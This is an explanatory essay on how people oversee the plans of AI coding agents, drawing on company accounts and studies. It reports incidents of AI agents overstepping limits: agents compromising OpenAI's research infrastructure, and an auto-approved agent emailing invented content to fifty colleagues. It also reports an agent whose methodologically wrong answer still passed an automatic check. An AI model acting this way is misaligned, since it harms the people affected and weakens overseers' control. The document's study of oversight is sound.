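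The order of the work also affects how early a person can test it. By default, agents tend to plan in layers, with every database change first, then the server, then the interface. ZenML's summary gives the example of a feature that can't run until all 1,200 lines are written. HumanLayer instead has agents build a small working version of the whole feature, starting with a page connected to a made-up server response, then adding the real service, then the database. A person can try the feature at each stage and object before later work depends on it.

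Reviewing the work in small steps suits projects where people discover what they want by using the software. It may also limit the elaborate designs that Kellogg saw from job candidates who planned the longest. But a reviewer who looks at one small change at a time may never consider the whole. Each of the retry library's 19 features was a reasonable addition to the version before it. Small steps also give little protection when one of them can't be undone, such as deleting old customer records.

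### A planning product that failed

Ayman Nadeem began 2026 convinced that planning would become the most important part of building software with AI. She built a desktop app, Nuanced, around that belief. In *Plan mode is dead* (2026), she explains why the app's approach failed and why she now thinks plan modes in general have become much less useful.

A developer who had been running several agents at once felt she was losing touch with her own software. She often had a product before she had consciously made any product decisions. Where she left the architecture vague, the agent filled the gaps, and its misunderstandings spread through several files before she noticed. She could not clearly trace her request through the agent's decisions to the code and the product's behavior.

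Nuanced was her attempt to create one. A user talked through an idea in a chat, and the system pointed out ambiguities and decisions that needed the user's input. The conversation produced a lasting specification, which the user reviewed, revised and approved before the agent built anything.

Early users had little interest in these specifications. They were long, and Nadeem herself struggled to keep her attention on the AI-generated prose. Her team added a guided tour of the important parts, but this only added more text to the screen. The fixed order of work also caused trouble, because users had to finish thinking before they could start building, and a first attempt often changes what a person wants.

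Meanwhile the models became better at exploring a codebase and making reasonable assumptions. As they could reliably make more decisions alone, Nuanced had fewer to put to the user. In Nadeem's view, better models competed with a better interface for human thinking, which she had not expected.

She says plan mode has served two purposes, giving agents sufficiently precise instructions and helping people understand what they were building. She thinks better models are quickly making the first purpose obsolete. The second matters more than ever, but she considers plan mode the wrong tool for it, especially as people run more agents in parallel.

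The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 translated Nadeem's essay in *Plan Mode才成标配，就有人宣布它「已死」* (2026; roughly, "Plan mode has only just become standard, and someone has declared it dead"). Instead of the old sequence, she proposes a loop in which the agent understands, acts, checks, clarifies and adjusts, then acts again. The person makes decisions in conversation as they arise. She considers the problem of understanding unsolved. Nobody can follow every conversation when hundreds of agents are changing one system, so the agents would need to pick out the few places where a person's attention matters most.

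In replies the outlet collected, someone who said they worked on Claude Code mostly agreed and used plan mode less and less, but sometimes had Claude produce diagrams, explanatory documents or interactive demonstrations for complicated changes to core systems. Another developer still valued plan mode in large codebases, arguing that people who can't examine the strategy first gradually stop understanding the code and end up reviewing it only as a formality.

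The failure of Nuanced is better evidence against long generated documents than against asking people to decide things early. A new product can fail for many reasons, and Nadeem's users were no keener on long plans than the practitioners in Felder's interviews, who skimmed them. Her point about reliable decisions also applies only when the model has the information it needs. A model may reliably work out from the codebase where a function belongs, but it can't work out when a refund period starts if nobody has written the policy down.

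### Fewer plans, or less say over direction

The claim that agents need fewer written plans is easily confused with the claim that people need less say over what agents build. Many programmers who use the newest models support the first claim. Zmiev (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Ate Your AI Factory*, argues that each new model makes the previous workflow unnecessary. Zmiev says that GPT-5.4 could already keep track of a long list of tasks without plan mode or a specification, and that elaborate rules now hold the best models back. Zmiev cites an experiment in which agents wrote a version of Zstd, a compression program, under 26 different testing instructions. Agents with no extra instructions did well above average.

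That experiment fixed the goal in advance, so it bears only on how agents work. Zmiev also concedes the point about direction, saying that getting the requirements from the user is the one part of specification-driven development still worth keeping.

Jeff (2026), the same fffej who let Codex build the retry library unsupervised, takes a similar position in *N things I believe about coding with LLMs*. Jeff has given up plan mode because models now plan without asking permission, and advises people to be clear about the outcomes they want before they start. An agent that plans unasked still makes the decisions a plan would have shown, so a person who drops plan mode needs another opportunity to make the important ones.

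Twill, a small team whose agents write most of the code, made its specifications more detailed as the agents took on more work. *Is the software factory working?* (Cate, 2026) reports that the team's merged pull requests rose 24-fold in six months, while the share that added features fell from 66% to 16%. That is still nearly six times as many pull requests adding features as before. Features were the bottleneck because the team had only two engineers, whereas agents could produce far more of the mechanical work on tests and other safeguards. By September the team was building fewer, larger features and writing more detailed specifications to support them. One team's experience can't show that the specifications made the features better, but it counts against the idea that specifications become useless once agents write the code.

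Osmani (2026), in *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*, suggests a division of work that fits most of these accounts. People decide at the start what the product is for, how good it must be and, if they care, how the system should be designed. They then review code only where automatic checks break down or where a choice will affect later maintenance. People still set the direction this way, without having to approve every plan.

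### When nobody can read the code

The operator of the healthcare platform that Ferris and Bonilla studied could not review its code line by line because she had no software training. The platform supports scheduling, payroll and note-taking, with access control, backups and audits in the background. The researchers interviewed her twice and, where they could, compared her account with six months of project records.

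For each feature, she described what she wanted and approved or revised the agent's proposed approach. The agent wrote the code, the tests ran, and a second agent reviewed the change without seeing the first one's conversation. She then tried the feature in staging, a private copy of the system, and decided whether to release it. For difficult decisions, she could ask models from several companies the same question, and each answered without seeing the others' replies. Agents could also suggest lessons for future sessions, but she decided which ones to add to the project's rulebook. She kept control mainly over work that would last or would affect the practice.

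Staging worked well for anything she could see, such as whether a page behaved as she intended. She was also strict about tests: "I don't trust a test just because it passes." Checking that a test could detect a particular failure meant recreating the failure on purpose and confirming that the test failed. Ferris and Bonilla later compared the accumulated checks with four outside security references that nobody had consulted while building them. The checks covered 69 of 84 items (82%). This shows that most of the listed concerns had been anticipated, but not that the platform was secure.

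The clearest failures were in parts of the system she couldn't see. Besides the monitors that never confirmed a usable backup, one audit stopped running without reporting a failure. A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result. If 85 of 100 checks passed, 5 failed and 10 never started, it would show a pass rate of 94% instead of 85%. In the most serious incident, a monitor misclassified a long-running job as failed and kept trying to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

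Ferris and Bonilla describe one project with no comparison and do not report how often the operator's early approval stopped a bad approach, so their account doesn't show whether plans or results deserve more attention. It does complicate the advice to judge results, because the operator judged the backups and audits by another program's report, whereas the direct way to check a backup is to restore it.

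### Three mistakes in one refund page

Suppose the online shop wants fewer phone calls about refunds, so it asks for a page where customers can request refunds. Most callers have already requested one and want to know why the money takes two weeks to arrive, so the page is the wrong goal. The agent's plan also stores half-finished requests in the customer's browser. This is the wrong architecture because the shop's customers often switch devices, and a request started on a phone can't be continued on a laptop. The plan correctly calls for refunding the price paid, but a coding bug refunds the full price to customers who used a discount voucher.

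The agent writes its plan on Monday, has a first slice working on Tuesday and finishes on Thursday. The shop releases the page on Friday.

| Checkpoint | Wrong goal | Wrong architecture | Coding bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation about the aim, Monday morning | Found if somebody asks why customers call | No design exists yet | No code exists yet |
| Plan review, Monday afternoon | Usually missed, because the plan matches the request | Found if the reviewer asks about a second device | Missed, because the plan is right |
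| First working slice, Tuesday | Found if customer service staff try it | Found if somebody switches devices | Found only if the slice handles vouchers |
| Code review and tests, Thursday | Missed | Visible in the code, but the work needs rebuilding | Found if a test uses a discounted order |
| Use after release, later weeks | Found if the shop counts its calls | Found through complaints | Found in the accounts, after the shop has lost money |

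Plan review is most useful for architecture, where a single question can expose a flaw. *The model will hand you a confident plan for anything* (Leth, 2026) describes building an app called Reckon, for which Claude Code proposed keeping the user's list of categories in the app's settings. Leth asked what would happen with two devices. The app's settings don't sync, so the categories wouldn't have either, and the list moved into the main data model. The new design needed its own way to handle deletions and to keep track of the default category if the user renamed it. Leth knew to ask from having shipped apps that sync. Someone without that experience might have found the problem only after using the app on a second device.

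Leth also found that reviewing a finished plan usually meant tidying its details and leaving the model's original overall design unchanged. A reviewer who is busy improving the wording of the refund form could approve the browser storage without thinking about it. The short design document that HumanLayer now uses might help if the agent lists storage as a decision.

Thursday's tests could catch the voucher bug with little effort, while Monday's review would not help. The plan states the right rule, so an agent writing tests from it only needs to think of trying a discounted order. Someone reading the code might also spot the bug, but would have to notice which of two prices the calculation uses.

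Recognizing the wrong goal takes someone who knows why customers call, and a developer may not. An employee who answers the phones could explain it in a few minutes on Monday, or after seeing the first slice on Tuesday. Suppose a ten-minute conversation has an even chance of catching a wrong goal and saving a 40-hour week of work. By the break-even rule, it saves more time than it takes if more than one goal in 120 is wrong. After Friday, the shop can discover the mistake by comparing the number of calls before and after the release, but only if somebody counted them beforehand.

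## Which decisions laboratories and companies keep for people

The shop's developer could approve the refund plan but didn't know why customers were calling, and the staff who knew had no part in approving it. Any company that uses coding agents has to decide who chooses the goal, who approves the architecture and who can stop the work. Several have published their arrangements, which show who has this authority but contain much less information about how well people use it.

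### Goals, designs and the power to stop

In Anthropic's playbook for engineering teams, the team approves a specification of the goal before an engineer gives it to Claude in plan mode. Anthropic tells the engineer to ask what the change could break, which step is riskiest and which options Claude rejected. The engineer revises the plan until a colleague who never saw the conversation could build the feature from it alone. Engineers can approve routine changes, but a tech lead or architect must approve any that the company classes as higher risk. A log records who accepted each plan.

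Claude can then edit the code without asking about each change. Once a team has good safeguards, the playbook makes this the default for routine work if the specification is tight, a mistake could do little damage and tests already cover the code. In a separate post on agents, Anthropic says that people would rather judge the overall strategy than each step. They can still interrupt at any point. They do so only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones, while Claude stops to check with them about twice as often. As the work gets harder, people depend more on the agent to notice when it needs their input.

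Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) recommends that people who work with agents for months write down a long-term goal and name the agents that may suggest new projects. In one case, a manager at Anthropic inherited a large backlog of tasks and had agents sort it and write the simpler changes. At first, people reviewed every decision the agents made and marked those that needed human input. They then taught the agents to raise such decisions, including any with hard trade-offs. This saves people a lot of attention, but an agent can raise only the trade-offs it recognises. The article promotes a product for such teams and doesn't report how many decisions the agents should have raised but didn't.

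One team at OpenAI relies much less on human approval. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how Codex wrote every line of the team's internal product, about a million lines in five months. The engineers set priorities, turn users' feedback into acceptance criteria and check the outcome. They may review pull requests but don't have to, and agents often merge their own work.

The engineers control the architecture by fixing it in advance. Within each area of the product, code must follow a set order of layers, and automatic checks reject any connection that runs the wrong way. Other checks limit file size, and such a limit might have stopped 19 features from accumulating in one class of the retry library. But the checks enforce only the rules somebody thought to write. The team spent every Friday cleaning up poor code until it automated that work too, and Lopopolo says they don't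 yet know how well the architecture will stay coherent over several years. At an event in December 2025, Chris Nicholson of OpenAI spoke of "keeping humans responsible for every line that ships", but Lopopolo's team can ship lines that none of its members has read.

*When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes a team in Google's Office of the CTO that could no longer keep up with its agents' output. One pull request, which included a rewritten dashboard, was too large for any single reviewer to understand. The team stopped commenting on the style of disposable code and focused on architectural blueprints. Reviewers in distant time zones can now approve a change provided its tests pass, which avoids 12-hour delays. This is sensible for mechanical faults, but a change that follows a mistaken plan would also pass tests written from that plan.

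Stripe, a payments company that doesn't sell coding agents, skips plan approval for much of its agents' work. Stripe's *Minions* describes a typical job as starting with an engineer's chat message and ending with a pull request, with no interaction in between. Stripe merges more than 1,300 of these pull requests a week. People review the code but write none of it. The agents don't merge their own work, according to an interview with a Stripe engineer on How I AI. Skipping plan approval suits the tasks involved, since InfoQ (2026) reports that the agents do best on well-defined jobs such as changing settings or updating the libraries a program relies on. For such jobs, the request already contains most of the plan, and a bad result usually means only one rejected pull request.

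Spotify made a similar choice for changes that affect many codebases at once. *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) explains that engineers describe the change in ordinary language and an agent writes it, while the process for reviewing and merging is unchanged. The company also keeps to a small set of standard technologies. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* points out that this spares teams unnecessary decisions. Agents therefore have fewer architectural choices to get wrong.

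| | Who chooses the goal | Who approves the architecture | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's playbook | Whoever approves the specification | The engineer, or a tech lead or architect if the risk is higher | The engineer, at any point |
| OpenAI's product team | The engineers, drawing on users' feedback | The engineers, in advance, with automatic checks | Any engineer who chooses to review, though agents can merge without one |
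| Google's CTO office team | The developer who prompts the agent | Colleagues who review the blueprint | Reviewers, and software that checks permissions before an agent acts |
| Stripe's unattended agents | The engineer who sends the message | The reviewer, once the code exists | The reviewer, by refusing to merge |
| Spotify's background agent | The engineer who defines the change | The company, through its standard technologies | The reviewer, by refusing to merge |

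People choose the goal in every row, but often it is a single engineer, who may know as little about the customers as the shop's developer did. In their accounts, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't report how often anyone rejected a plan. According to Plannotator, which makes a tool for reviewing plans, Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made most of the planning decisions. This suggests that people use their authority. But a person who clicks the recommended option has also made a decision, so the finding doesn't show how much thought went into the decisions.

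### Overnight work at Rakuten

The Japanese internet company Rakuten lets agents work through the night. Yusuke Kaji, who manages Rakuten's AI for business, says in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* that with earlier models, an agent that started in the wrong direction would spend a long time correcting course or never finish. One bad assumption could ruin a job meant to run for five hours or a full day, and only a person who checked in could catch it.

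Kaji says Claude Fable 5 notices its mistakes before he points them out. It rechecks its assumptions as it works and compares each step with the original purpose. He used to divide work into small, well-defined pieces but can now hand over a whole task.

If the claim is right, the time saved could be large. Suppose one in five eight-hour jobs starts in the wrong direction. If nobody notices until morning, the average loss is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 hours per job. If the agent detects the mistake after an hour, the average loss falls to 0.2 hours.

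However, the account was published by Anthropic, which sells the model, and it doesn't say how many jobs failed before or how many fail now. Newer models, including Fable 5.2, still relied on their first attempts in Epoch AI's research tasks, so the improvement may not extend to every kind of work. Rereading the request would also not have shown the refund agent that the 30 days start on delivery.

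The account's second claim is that progress increasingly depends on a person who can decide what to do with the agents' results. This is less convenient for a company that sells agents, which makes it a little more credible. Rakuten's agents close issues roughly ten times faster than before, but the organisation keeps taking on more tasks, and "Adding more agents doesn't add judgment." The constraint on building agents has also shifted from who can write code to who understands the business problem.

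Kaji's team nonetheless finds that the number of tasks needing a person stays manageable. Both statements can be true. Suppose people once made a decision on each of 20 tasks a week, and agents now take on 200. If one in ten needs a person, people still make 20 decisions, but if one in four does, they make 50. The arrangement works only while agents can tell routine choices from important ones. The agents in Anthropic's own game-building experiment showed poor taste, which is a reason for caution about relying on them to do this.

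### When agents plan AI research

AI laboratories also use coding agents to build AI. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI believes it now has an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

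OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced by type of research activity and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. Agents could still influence many choices of direction, because such a choice may take one sentence while the code that follows fills hundreds of files. The frequency of human intervention is more informative than this share. In the preceding six months, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

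Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that people at the company supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method, and that Claude still falls well short of people in choosing goals.

One of Anthropic's experiments shows how far agents can get once people have chosen the problem. The agents had to find ways for a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one. The lowest useful score was what the weak model achieved alone, and the highest was what the strong model achieved when it trained on correct answers. Anthropic measured how much of the gap each attempt recovered:

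share recovered = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

If the two limits were 60 and 80, for example, recovering 97% of the gap would mean scoring 79.4. Two researchers recovered about 23% in a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of roughly $18,000, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the result doesn't show that the agents can decide which scores are worth raising. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

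Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can suggest a better next step than a researcher. The company found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken a detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the suggestions with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

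The test favours the models, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher's decision could have been better. In a check on 127 moments when the researcher's decision was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Let *s* be the share of all moments that are detours. Taking both figures at face value, the model would win this share of comparisons overall:

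0.64*s* + 0.20(1 − *s*)

This exceeds one half only if *s* is above about 0.68. Researchers would have to be taking a detour at more than two-thirds of such moments for Claude's suggestions to be better than their decisions more often than not. The suggestions could still be useful as a second opinion, as long as the researcher can tell when to take them. The judge was also a Claude model, so it may have favoured Claude's suggestions.

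At Google, people likewise define success before the system starts. Google Research's *A New Era of Discovery* (2026) describes Empirical Research Assistance, which is given a well-defined problem and a scoring system, then proposes new concepts and searches through thousands of versions of the code. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas. In Epoch AI's tests, models were already better at suggesting research than at setting it up.

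Anthropic argues that even if Claude never develops good research judgement, people who spend their time setting direction will each guide far more work. This may also make it harder for them to understand that work. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

OpenAI has also halted or restricted some of its own work. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service used for training. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, on its latest models intended for deployment. In August, it restricted work on its Astra model because of possible critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of what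 this freed. A laboratory that wants to slow down therefore also has to decide what to do with the computing power this frees.

These decisions came after the agents had caused damage or shown worrying abilities, so they don't show that anyone can spot a dangerous research plan in advance. OpenAI's post doesn't name the people who made the decisions, and Fortune (2026) noted that the post was published under the company's name rather than an author's.

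### The oversight fallacy

A named person with the power to stop an agent may still be unable to use that power well. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study published by the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that companies often give people this responsibility without the means to fulfil it. They observed a computational biology laboratory that tests whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary laboratory tasks. Oversight is demanding in science because scientists need correct numbers and also have to defend the methods that produced them.

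In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a light was on and when it was off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but it used a single fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic check. The lead researcher called the answer "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The team discovered the error only by going through the agent's steps.

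Another task involved labelling when a fly's leg was on the ground. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The code still runs and the graph looks plausible. The lead researcher does a quick check by plotting the left and right legs, which should alternate as a fly walks. The plot reveals badly mangled data, but the legs may still appear to alternate when every label is off by one frame.

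Passi and Singh draw on these cases and earlier research to set out four conditions for effective oversight. People need adequate knowledge of what the system can and can't do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over its behaviour, and the ability to intervene in time. The first three make the fourth useful, because people need to know when to press a pause button for it to help. Passi and Singh find that the agent products they observed emphasise intervention and sometimes control, because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than giving a usable account of what an agent has done.

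Simply recording more doesn't solve this. Passi and Singh cite a group of five agents that had to find the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and checking their reasoning would have meant reading 7,230 words.

The person whose plan depended on the forbidden network connection had control and could have intervened in time, but lacked the knowledge to do so. If that person's approval is logged, they can become what Passi and Singh, using Madeleine Clare Elish's term, call a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure that others shaped. More reliable agents can make this problem worse if reviewers become less careful.

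People can avoid some failures by giving the agent more of the plan in advance, but the laboratory found this difficult too. A sparse prompt left the agent to choose its own method, and its assumptions were sometimes wrong. A detailed prompt could "smuggle a solution", leaving the agent only to assemble what the scientists had already worked out. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse prompt and cost more to run with the detailed one. A company faces the same choice when it writes a specification. If its experts spell out everything they know, the company loses much of the benefit of delegating.

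The fieldwork shows convincingly that a correct result can hide a faulty method, but it doesn't measure whether meeting the four conditions reduces errors. The laboratory was also testing the agents, so its staff examined the agents' work more closely than a busy software team would. Passi was one of the researchers who interviewed the 17 developers discussed earlier, so the two studies are not fully independent.

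### Responsibility for an approved plan

Passi and Singh want companies that build agents and companies that use them to share responsibility for oversight. Builders should make it easy to trace part of a result back to the steps that produced it. Companies that use agents should specify who can halt a job, withdraw an agent's access, demand a rerun or contest a result, and give these people enough time and training. Before anything goes wrong, they should also secure the right to inspect the builder's records. Anthropic's playbook covers part of this by naming who approves which plans, but it doesn't specify how much time an engineer should have for approving them.

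A company also has to decide what its approvals cover. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) distinguishes the task a person requests, the operations an agent performs and the outcome that results. A person can approve dozens of reasonable operations without approving the outcome they produce together.

Boonstra at Google had a similar experience after asking an agent to create a button. The agent was running with automatic approval and clicked the new button to test it. The button was meant for an agent that sends email, but Boonstra hadn't specified that agent's address, so the testing agent connected to an old email agent without safeguards. Fifty colleagues received emails full of invented content, which nobody had authorised anyone to send. The team now uses software that verifies permission before an agent uses any tool. This might have blocked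 the emails, but it still checks each operation separately.

Huang argues that regulation has the same gap. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems but, in Huang's reading, never specifies the level at which that oversight must operate. The Article does require oversight in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use. It also requires that people be able to understand the system's limits, guard against over-relying on it, override its output and stop it. These requirements resemble Passi and Singh's four conditions. Huang's criticism is still fair, because a company could satisfy much of the wording with a person who monitors operations and never considers the goal.

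The Article covers oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, while they are in use. A coding agent that plans a shop's refund page would probably fall outside it. If the agent were building AI software to screen applicants, the Article would apply to that software but would not require anyone to review the agent's plan. For most of the plans discussed here, companies have to decide for themselves who is responsible for reviewing them.

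Huang draws a stricter test from a Google DeepMind framework, which proposes delegating a task only if its outcome can be verified automatically. Huang argues that a person who can't formally specify the expected outcome of an instruction is giving the agent a licence, not a task. The test works well for a compiler or a theorem, but it would rule out much ordinary product work, because the shop can't verify that a refund page reduces phone calls until customers have used it for several weeks.

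The shop could instead have each person approve the decisions they know about. The head of customer service would approve the goal and confirm when the refund period starts, and an engineer would approve where the page stores its data. The log would then record what each of them approved, and the engineer would not be held responsible for a refund policy that someone else was supposed to check.
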